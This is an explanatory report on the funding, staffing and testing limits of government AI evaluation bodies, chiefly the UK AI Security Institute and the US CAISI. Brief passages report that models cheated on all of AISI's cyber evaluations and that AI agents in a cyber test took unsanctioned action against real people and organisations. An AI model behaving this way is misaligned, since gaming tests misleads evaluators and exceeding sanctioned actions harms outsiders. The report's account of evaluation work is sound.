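# How much money government AI evaluation bodies can put to use

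## Three public bodies that test AI, and what limits their work

Governments began to test advanced AI models in 2023. Before that, the companies that built the models did most of the testing, and outsiders had no way to check the results. Three public bodies now test models: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing center (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or useful advice on making a biological weapon, and for weak points in the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Whether more money would lead to more testing depends on whether the work is limited by funding or by a shortage of engineers, computing power or models that developers are willing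 to hand over.

### The three bodies

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 out of an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers argued that companies tested their own models to no common standard, and that tests bearing on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute has an advisory role and does not regulate companies, declare models safe, or have a say over their release. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government, according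 to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports one peer's worry that any such move takes 12 months, or about three generations of leading models. The institute continued to publish test results through the autumn.

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration launched it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *Trump admin takes safety out of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies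 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By 12 October, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISSI's job is to be the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses foreign models. Its role is advisory, like AISI's, but its position is less secure. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked its staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials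 to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials there.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office as part of its own staff in 2024 to help carry out and enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and in particular its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the Act, the Commission can test these models, request information from the companies that provide them and impose sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Testing is one of the office's many duties. One of its six units works on AI safety, while others promote AI in fields such as robotics and health. Unlike its counterparts in London and Washington, the office may use a test to investigate a suspected breach of the rules, so a company's lawyers may challenge the result.

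### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how well its safeguards hold. In the quickest kind, a model answers hundreds of questions and another model marks the answers. Testers may also give a model tools and a long task to finish alone, ask a weapons or security expert to probe it, or compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber test to date, a model has to break into a simulated company network. It is a good case to follow because AISI has published the test's timetable and some of its costs.

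The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers for access to their models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI worked with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. With safeguards on, a model may refuse to attack a network, which leaves testers unable to measure its skill. AISI would like more than this. Its October 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed what good testing requires: a version of the model without the usual training to refuse, the ability to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own testers.

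AISI had started work on the network months earlier. It spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this sort had a weak path built in for the model to find, but the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that this one had no planted route. AISI generally prepares this far ahead because a developer close to launch leaves it little time. It writes, reviews and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it sets up the model.

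The run itself was short, lasting from 10 to 13 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts, and the median attempt took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. Twelve attempts at that price come to about $2,000, far less than five months of skilled work costs. Other tests take longer to run. The institute's 2024 plan had three depths: automated tests that finish within a few days, fuller tests with manual work over one to two weeks, and expert probing or studies with human volunteers over several weeks. A worrying result at one depth would trigger the next.

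Evaluators then have to find out what happened in each attempt. A transcript is the log of one attempt and typically includes the instructions, the model's running commentary and every tool it used, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which AISI researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. At 24 pages each, that would be more than 150,000 pages. The researchers found refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating makes a model look stronger, because the model earns the score without doing the task. According to a July 2026 entry in *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

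AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. AISI also shares findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

### The smallest input sets the output

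Every stage of that process used something up. Staff built the network and analysed the logs, computing power (compute, for short) ran the model, and OpenAI's permission made the pre-release test possible. The simplest model of a testing body supposes that each test needs all three and that none can stand in for another. Let *S* be the number of good tests that the staff could carry through in a year, *C* the number that the compute would cover, and *A* the number that access to models allows. The body then completes

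*N* = min(*S*, *C*, *A*),

the smallest of the three. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who used fixed proportions of this sort to describe whole economies. The input with the smallest number is the binding constraint: more of it would raise output, while more of the others would not. "Good" matters in the definition, because a body can nearly always run a few more shallow tests, and AISI itself has warned against strong claims from automated tests alone.

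Money affects *S* and *C* in the formula because it pays salaries and buys computing time, but it does not oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model.

Suppose a hypothetical body has enough staff to complete 12 tests a year and enough compute for 20. Developers offer it six models a year in one scenario and 30 in the other, for one test each.

| Models offered | Budget | Staff permit | Compute permits | Access permits | Good tests |
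|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | original | 12 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | doubled | 24 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | original | 12 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| 30 | doubled | 24 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| 30 | tripled | 36 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If six models are available, doubling the budget produces no extra tests, because half the staff already had no model to test. If thirty are available, staff are the limit, and doubling the budget doubles the number of tests, provided that the body can hire fast enough. It could also run more tests on its original budget by moving some spare compute money to salaries. Tripling the budget yields only six more tests than doubling it, because the body runs out of models at two and a half times the original budget. That point is the body's absorptive capacity, the most it can spend in a period before extra money stops producing useful work.

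In practice, the inputs are more flexible than this. Contractors can do some of the work of staff, as SpecterOps did on Zero Energy. Automation can also replace some labour. CAISI used language models to search transcripts for cheating because it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to read every transcript by hand. AISI has released software that saves compute by ending a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough. It has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final product but available sooner. This would let it do more testing with scarce access.

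Each of these substitutes still needs some of the input it replaces. Staff must brief the contractors and check their work. AISI calibrates its automatic markers against scores from human experts, and in 2024 it still considered how similar a proxy must be an open question. In the invented case with six models, these substitutes might therefore let a doubled budget produce seven or eight good tests, but hardly twelve.

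A list of three inputs also leaves out a safe place to run dangerous tests, which money can pay for but which takes time to build. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it described security changes to its test systems and the work that remained.

### How to tell which constraint binds

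An outsider cannot observe *S*, *C* and *A* directly and has to rely on indirect signs. Unspent money is the easiest sign to look for, if the right figures are available. A body's allocation is the money it has permission to spend in a period, and its outturn is what it spent. If the outturn falls well short of the allocation, something other than the size of the budget probably limited the body that year. Spending the full allocation is weaker evidence that the budget was the limit. AISI, for instance, also gives research grants, so it could spend every pound while its testers waited for models.

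US figures can also mislead because they may be authorizations. An authorization is a law that permits Congress to fund something up to a certain sum, but the money comes only through a second law, an appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to authorize funding for CAISI. Even if Congress passed the bill, CAISI would get none of that funding without an appropriation.

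Unfilled posts suggest that a shortage of staff limits a body's work. They do not show whether skilled people are scarce or the body pays too little to attract them. If the problem is low pay, a larger budget helps only where the rules allow higher salaries.

When a testing body lacks access, there are models that developers never offer it for testing. A reader can look for them by comparing the list of major releases with the list of published tests, though some gaps will be tests that the body ran and kept secret. Open-weight models should be counted separately because anyone can download their files, so nobody has to offer them. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without the company's cooperation. A body can therefore test many open-weight models and still be severely short of access to other models.

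Compute is a harder limit to judge. Standard tests cap how much of it a model may use on a task, and the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising the cap changes the measured result. Success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the institute wrote with the security company Irregular, likewise concluded that testers need large compute budgets to see what recent models can do. If a model is still improving when it reaches the cap, the test has stopped too soon, probably for lack of compute.

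Time also limits testing. On Zero Energy, the older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours per successful attempt. One attempt of that length fills nearly half of a four-day testing window. More compute would let the tester run many attempts at once, but it would not necessarily make any one of them finish sooner. A run may therefore end early because the developer allowed too few days.

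## The UK AI Security Institute's budget and spending

AISI expected to receive £60 million in 2026–27, several times CAISI's $10 million a year. The Treasury then promised it another £120 million in October 2026. It is harder to work out how much of AISI's money is spent on testing, because the government publishes what it plans to give the institute, but the main spending tables in its accounts include AISI only in much larger totals.

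### From £100 million to £60 million a year

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner. Ministers later described £100 million as their investment in the institute itself, but this is almost certainly the same money. It was a total, not a yearly budget. If it covered the two financial years to March 2025, it came to about £50 million a year.

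The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, set aside £66 million for the institute in its 2025–26 research allocations, published in April 2025 (DSIT, 2025). This was just under 0.5% of a £13.9 billion research budget. DSIT allocated £184 million to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, in the same document.

In the Spending Review of June 2025, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, pledged £240 million to AISI, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. In its research plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) divided the sum evenly, at £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The annual amount was 9 percent less than the £66 million of 2025–26, and a flat sum buys less each year as pay and prices rise. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the plan, only AISI and the UK's contribution to EU programmes were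 allocated less in 2026–27 than in 2025–26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency's budget was to more than double by 2029–30.

A footnote in the plan says AISI's £60 million is meant "to maintain current operations", although the figure for 2025–26 was £66 million. DSIT did not explain the difference. The 2025–26 figure may have included one-off costs, or the department may not have expected AISI to need all of it. In June 2026, two months into the new financial year, AISI's website still gave its funding as £66 million a year. Either the page was out of date or AISI had received another £6 million.

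### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. The announcement does not give the period this money covers. It is probably a total for several years, since the Treasury specified "per year" for another item, £10 million to study how AI will change jobs.

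The extra money could plausibly cover three, four or five years. AISI's existing plan has three full financial years left after the current one, or four if the extra money starts in 2026–27. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government has funded all its new policies "over the forecast", which ends in 2031–32. Using that period would spread the money over five years from 2027–28.

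| Period assumed for the £120 million | Extra per year | Total per year, with the planned £60 million | Rise over plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40 million | £100 million | 67% |
| Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30 million | £90 million | 50% |
| Five years, 2027–28 to 2031–32 | £24 million | £84 million | 40% |

The three-year reading seems the most natural, because it ends with AISI's current plan and only five months of 2026–27 remained when Healey presented the Budget. The extra money could also be spent faster, and over two years it would double AISI's budget to £120 million. The five-year row is the least certain, because AISI has no published base budget after 2029–30 and the table assumes that the £60 million continues.

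All of these sums also assume that the government does not change the existing £60 million a year. The word "additional" suggests that it won't, but the Budget document mentions a future spending review, which could change this base. If the base stays the same, the first two readings both give AISI £360 million over the four years to March 2030, 50% more than the £240 million Reeves had pledged. Most of the increase could go on new work, because DSIT had already judged £60 million a year enough to continue existing work.

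### Money that went to other bodies

Most of the AI money in the Budget will not go to AISI. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, of which AISI's share is about a sixth. The Treasury classed £415 million of the total as AI security, but £295 million of that is for purposes other than AISI.

The biggest of these is a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. It includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, whether outbreaks or attacks. The remaining £65 million will pay for stronger disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. The lab's £100 million is not part of AISI's budget. The Treasury listed the lab separately from AISI, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it "a major new global institution". The two bodies may well end up sharing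 expertise, but AISI's job is to test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

The lab will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its cash funding. Credits are prepaid use of a company's models. The lab cannot use them to pay biologists or buy equipment, and providing them probably costs the companies less than their face value. AISI tests models from both companies, but the Treasury announced the credits for the lab and none for AISI.

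Two cyber projects make up the rest of the £415 million. A £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, and £25 million of that will go to British companies through a challenge fund. A £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will search critical infrastructure for weaknesses. Both projects will use AI for defence, whereas AISI measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

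It is less clear whether the new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is part of AISI. The unit is not among the security measures the Treasury listed on 24 October, and the item on AISI's £120 million does not mention it. Until the government clarifies this, it is safer to leave the £40 million out of AISI's budget.

### What AISI has spent

All the figures so far are allocations and plans. Outturn would be a better guide to whether funding limits AISI's work.

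| Financial year | Allocation or plan | Outturn in DSIT's table of main spending areas |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | £100 million, if it covered both years | No separate line |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | No separate line |
| 2026–27 | £60 million, plus any share of the £120 million | Year still running |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year, plus any share of the £120 million | – |

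The table of main spending areas in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists actual spending since 2021–22 under 12 headings. The smallest in 2025–26 was the Geospatial Commission at £158.7 million, more than twice AISI's allocation, so AISI's spending must be included in a broader heading, such as "Other Science and Research" (£440.7 million) or "Other" (£600 million). Each of those two headings changed by more than £100 million in a single year, which is enough to obscure any change in AISI's spending. The figures therefore do not show whether AISI underspent or overspent in any year.

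DSIT's explanation of its unspent money gives a partial indication of whether AISI spent its budget. British budgeting rules generally count research as capital spending, so most of AISI's money probably falls under that heading. In 2025–26, DSIT spent £132.4 million less than its capital budget of almost £14.5 billion. It attributed £21.3 million of the shortfall to a supercomputer project in its AI Group, the part of the department to which AISI most likely belonged, and did not mention AISI. The causes it named add up to about £104 million, which leaves £28 million unexplained. That remainder could easily include an AISI underspend of a few million pounds, or an AISI overspend offset by savings elsewhere. A very large underspend, such as half the institute's budget, seems unlikely because DSIT explained an item as small as £5.1 million.

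Papers the UK Parliament published on the department's mid-year budget changes also use broad headings. For example, they list an extra £40.5 million for government AI projects under "Modernising and reforming the work of the Government Functions".

Even a published outturn would need careful interpretation. In its plans to 2029–30, DSIT said it would move some money between years and take money from programmes that underspent, and warned that its planned figures would not necessarily match outturn. If AISI spent £55 million of its £60 million, the unspent £5 million might mean that it could not hire enough people, or equally that a supplier delivered late and the bill fell in the following April.

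After AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, its spending should appear in that department's accounts, where it may be just as hard to find. DSIT restated its figures for earlier years after previous reorganisations, so the total for a given year may differ depending on whether it was published before or after a reorganisation.

A Freedom of Information request for AISI's actual spending, broken down by year and into pay, contracts, compute and grants, would clear up most of the uncertainty in this section. In September 2024 somebody used the Freedom of Information Act to ask what DSIT had spent on the AI Safety Summit, the two-day international meeting of November 2023. DSIT's *Response* (2024), sent 18 days later, gives the cost as £27.7 million in 2023–24. That equals about 40 percent of AISI's allocation for 2025–26, though none of it paid for testing. The reply shows that the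 department could separate out the cost of a single project.

### Pay, contracts and compute

Neither DSIT's plans nor AISI's description of its own funding divides the budget that way, so any breakdown is an estimate. Pay is the easiest part to approximate. If each member of the technical staff costs £200,000 a year, including salary, benefits, premises and other overhead, a hundred of them would cost £20 million, or 30 percent of £66 million, and 150 would cost £30 million. In either case, more than half of the budget would go to policy and support teams, outside contractors, computing, security and grants. But the £200,000 is an assumption. A hundred technical staff would have to cost £330,000 each to take up half of the budget, so the conclusion is fairly safe if the true number is close to a hundred. It is less safe if the number is 150, because they would reach half of the budget at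 £220,000 each.

Some of AISI's compute is funded from outside its own budget. It has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, through the AI Research Resource (a group of supercomputers for AI researchers) and the government's programme to build an even larger machine. In DSIT's allocations for 2025–26, money for the AI Research Resource came under UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. AISI's £66 million therefore understates the resources available to it.

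The £1.5 billion is the cost of the whole programme, however, and AISI shares the machines with researchers across the country. Its priority access is worth only as much as the computing time it uses. A public supercomputer also cannot run a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra unless the developer hands over the model's files. AISI therefore has to use the developer's own systems for most tests of unreleased models. The supercomputers are more useful for work on open-weight models and for AISI's own research.

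### Research grants

AISI also gives grants to universities and non-profit organisations. These grants may eventually lead to better testing methods, but they do not fund tests of any models, so any estimate of what AISI spends on tests must exclude them.

The Systemic Safety Grants are the best documented of AISI's funding schemes. Ministers announced them at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and AISI ran them with two public research funders. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the scheme had £8.5 million in total. Its first phase had £4 million for about 20 projects, an average of about £200,000 each. A later scheme, the Challenge Fund, is open to researchers and non-profit organisations worldwide. SC Magazine UK described its aim as research into controls that let people monitor AI systems and intervene when the systems work on their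 own. AISI also backs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend.

AISI puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, but it does not say which years this covers or how the money is divided between schemes. The total may already include the £8.5 million, so adding the two could count that money twice. AISI also refers to its "ability to mobilize" the money, so the total could include contributions from partners.

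If AISI had paid out the full £15 million in 2025–26, grants would have taken about 23 percent of its budget and left £51 million for everything else. Spread evenly over three years, the same sum would have taken about 8 percent a year and left £61 million. The second case is closer to how research grants usually work, since projects tend to run for a year or more and funders often pay in stages. Grants therefore probably don't dominate AISI's spending.

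AISI also spends some of the remaining £51 million to £61 million on work other than testing. It lists alignment, control and societal resilience among its research topics. Control is about how to supervise AI systems that may not behave as intended, and societal resilience is about how a country can cope as AI spreads through critical industries. Other staff brief ministers and allied governments. Some projects are hard to classify as either testing or other work. Inspect, the free software that AISI built for running evaluations, supports its own tests and those of many outsiders. An experiment on how chatbots persuade people, which AISI published in *Science*, measured a capability, as a test does, but was also academic research.

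Dividing AISI's funding by the number of models it has tested greatly overstates the price of a test. DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The £100 million allocated in 2023 and the £66 million for 2025–26 total £166 million, or about £5.5 million for each of 30 models. But that total also covers grants, policy briefings and long-term research, and AISI may not have spent all of it.

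### Headcount

AISI's published staff numbers are less precise than its budget figures. In June 2026, its website listed "100+ technical staff". DSIT's annual report for the year to March, presented to Parliament on 14 July, said the institute had grown to more than 100. In November, AISI's home page still listed "over 100 technical staff" and added that the institute was "scaling quickly".

These figures are minimums, so the unchanged wording does not show whether AISI's technical staff grew between June and November. AISI's website also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams without giving their size, so total headcount cannot be calculated from these figures. Dividing £66 million by 100 gives £660,000 per technical employee, but this is an upper limit because AISI has more than 100 technical staff and the money also pays for much else.

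The lack of a precise number matters more now that the budget is about to grow. If the £120 million covers three years and AISI keeps dividing its money as it does now, it will need about 67% more technical staff. It could hire fewer people by spending a larger share on contractors, compute or grants. Grants are the easiest of these to expand quickly, but they would add hardly any tests.

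## The US center's budget and spending

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). ABC News put this at about one-eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart. People also cite figures of $11 million, $15 million and $55 million, mainly because they count different things. The $10 million is the best guide to what CAISI can expect each year, at least until Congress settles CAISI's 2027 budget.

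### Ten, eleven or fifteen million dollars

The $10 million comes from a statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending law and told agencies how to divide their money. President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the budget year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The statement told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The words "up to" mean that Congress did not guarantee CAISI the full $10 million. Advocates for more funding tend to leave them out. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote in an April letter to House appropriators that CAISI had $10 million.

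CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In March 2024, NIST requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to a letter to the House from the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). Congress extended the 2024 arrangements through September 2025 instead of passing a new budget for fiscal 2025.

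NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which the administration sent to Congress in April 2026, is the source of the $11 million figure. It lists an "existing base" of that size for CAISI. NIST may have planned to give CAISI a little more than Congress suggested. NIST's total for AI in 2026, $56 million, was also $1 million above the figure in the statement. The extra million for CAISI may instead be an allowance for rising costs. NIST added $947,000 to its AI budget for this reason, which would bring $10 million to about $11 million, but the allowance was for all of NIST's AI work, and CAISI's proportional share would be less than $200,000.

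The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at roughly $15 million a year. It adds the yearly $10 million to a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. The General Services Administration runs this fund to pay for upgrades to government computer systems. NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 show a $4.3 million transfer from that agency for IT modernization. The transfer is close to half of the loan and could be a first instalment, but the accounts do not link it to CAISI.

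Whatever the transfer was for, loan money runs out and an agency may have to repay it. So $15 million may be a fair estimate of what CAISI could spend in each of those two years, but it overstates the center's regular income. The Institute for Progress also signed the April letter that gave CAISI's funding as $10 million.

### The other $45 million

The largest figures include the rest of NIST's AI research. Subtracting CAISI's $10 million from the $55 million in the 2026 statement leaves $45 million, as does subtracting the $11 million base from NIST's own total of $56 million. This money pays for research on measuring the performance, reliability and security of AI systems, and for guidelines, benchmarks and technical standards. Some of it probably helps CAISI indirectly, since better benchmarks are useful to anyone who tests models. But treating the full $55 million as the US budget for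 testing advanced models overstates CAISI's share more than fivefold.

Unlike Britain's accounts for AISI, NIST's accounts for its AI work as a whole compare money received with money used. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million, or 75 percent, meaning it legally committed that amount, for example by signing contracts. In the same year it obligated 97 percent of its money for quantum research and 98 percent of its money for biotechnology.

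A gap this large suggests that something other than the budget held back NIST's AI work that year. NIST had the equivalent of 67 full-time employees for 81 AI posts, or 83 percent, the same proportion as in quantum research and biotechnology, so vacancies do not explain why AI lagged behind those two fields. Delayed contracts or grants are a more likely cause, in a year when the president changed and CAISI changed its name for the first time.

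How far this applies to CAISI is uncertain. The shortfall was $12.8 million, more than CAISI's entire $10 million budget, so at least $2.8 million of it must have come from elsewhere in NIST. CAISI may have spent all of its money, or very little. NIST then planned to obligate $70 million on AI in fiscal 2026, $14 million more than Congress gave it for that year, which suggests it carried the unspent money forward. If CAISI received a share of that money, it may have spent more than $10 million in 2026.

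### The request for 2027

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget to about $27 million. That would be roughly a third of AISI's budget, up from an eighth now on the same comparison. CAISI was the only part of NIST the administration proposed to expand; it wanted to cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that cut would come from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had requested, but quantum research would also lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million.

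The better figure for the request is $27 million, though some accounts give $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, shows CAISI rising by $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing for a July hearing, divides that $17 million into $16.053 million to expand CAISI and the $947,000 allowance for rising costs. NIST's base of $11 million plus the $16.053 million comes to about $27 million. The $28 million in the slides appears to include the allowance as well.

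NIST said $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The new $11 million equals CAISI's existing base, so the two are easy to confuse. In its briefing, the House committee calls the new money "a base of $11 million", although it is an addition to the base.

The submission also divides the increase, which is entirely for CAISI, by type of spending. This is the closest thing to a breakdown of CAISI's costs, because the figures for previous years in NIST's table cover quantum research and biotechnology as well as AI.

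| Type of spending | Share of the $16.1 million increase | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and other services | 37% | $6.0 million |
| Pay and benefits | 32% | $5.1 million |
| Equipment and supplies | 13% | $2.1 million |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 12% | $1.9 million |
| Grants | 5% | $0.8 million |
| Travel, transport and printing | 1% | $0.1 million |

Pay and benefits account for less than a third of the new money. The table has no line for compute, which could come under services, equipment or miscellaneous charges, so it is unclear how much CAISI intended to spend on it.

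With the extra money, NIST set a target of eight published reports on tests of leading models in 2027, ten in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the targets were four a year in 2027 and 2028 and five a year after that. The increase would make CAISI's budget about two and a half times as large. NIST expected output to grow almost in proportion after a short delay, with targets double the lower ones in 2027 and about two and a half times as high from 2028.

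These are planning targets, and a single report can cover one or more models. CAISI has published reports, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

### Staff

The increase would create 34 posts. Twenty-nine would be for scientists, engineers and other specialists, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior experts in offensive cyber work. The other five would be for managers and administrators. NIST expected to fill the posts gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year. Pay and benefits would average about $203,000 per full-time equivalent.

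With all 34 people employed for a full year, pay and benefits would cost about $6.8 million, up from $5.1 million in the first year. If Congress then kept CAISI's budget at $27 million, the extra $1.7 million would have to come from contracts, equipment or other spending.

CAISI's present headcount is harder to establish because NIST's staffing table combines all of its AI work. For fiscal 2026 it lists 93 posts and the equivalent of 82 full-time employees. CAISI's base budget is about a fifth of NIST's AI budget, and the same share of the staff would be 16 people. Another rough estimate is about 17 people at $203,000 each, if CAISI spends 32 percent of its $11 million on pay and benefits, as it would with the new money.

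The agreement between these estimates is only mildly reassuring, because one depends on CAISI resembling the rest of NIST's AI work and the other on it resembling its own expansion plan. Neither covers contractors or employees on loan from other agencies (detailees), so CAISI could have twice as many people at work as its own budget pays for. It may also have fewer employees than the estimates suggest, because ABC News reported departures in 2026. If it has close to 16, adding 25 full-time employees in a single year would bring the total to about 41.

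### What Congress did with the request

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its bill for NIST and related agencies to the full House on 15 May 2026. According to Gates and Szakal, the bill would give $725.4 million to NIST's laboratory programmes, the part of the budget that includes CAISI. That is almost $119 million less than in 2026 but, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats, only $4 million less than the administration requested.

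The House total therefore leaves room for CAISI to receive up to the full $27 million if the House also accepts most of the administration's cuts to other research, which it might not do. Restoring quantum research alone to its previous level would take $29.5 million, nearly twice CAISI's proposed increase, and the money would have to come from other laboratory work.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text later than the House, on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. It was still a draft "in preparation for markup", the session where members amend a bill and vote on it. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI as one of the research fields that the bill supports. Both chambers still have to agree on one law. If they follow the practice of 2026, the statement attached to that law will set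 CAISI's share, and another "up to $10 million" would cover only a small part of the request.

For now, CAISI depends on temporary funding. Congress put off the wider dispute over spending until after the November elections (Kalra, 2026, *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*). It instead passed a stopgap law that keeps agencies open at existing funding levels until 11 December. The annual bills were still unfinished on 30 November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If the money runs out on 11 December, it will be the third funding lapse of the year.

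Another stopgap looks more likely than a full budget. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, said he expected one lasting "until sometime in February or March". The administration reportedly suggested 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Stopgap laws can include exceptions for particular programmes, and the White House has requested some, including for missile defence and fighting wildfires. Without an exception, CAISI's funding would stay at about its 2026 level.

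NIST assumed in its costing that the new posts would be filled for three-quarters of the year on average. If the money were delayed until the end of March, even someone hired as soon as it arrived could work for only half of the fiscal year. CAISI could then spend at most two-thirds of the planned pay in fiscal 2027, although NIST might be able to carry the rest into the following year, as it seems to have done after 2025.

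### Bills that would authorize more

Several bills would put CAISI into law and authorize a larger budget for it, without providing the money itself. Congress has already funded CAISI without such a law. An authorization would mainly make the center harder for a later administration to abolish and show appropriators how much funding other members of Congress support.

The bill that has gone furthest is Representative Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call reported that it would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is twice CAISI's current budget but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman,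 also wanted a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

At a hearing on 22 July, Obernolte repeated that the center would really need close to $100 million a year. Nobody at either session appears to have shown how that money would be divided between staff, compute and contracts, so the figure is better read as a sign of political support than as a costed plan. The bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary conduct a study recommending, among other things, how much funding the center should have.

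The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it too, again because the right number was unclear. If the limit stays in the bill and is low, CAISI could have money for more specialists than it could legally hire.

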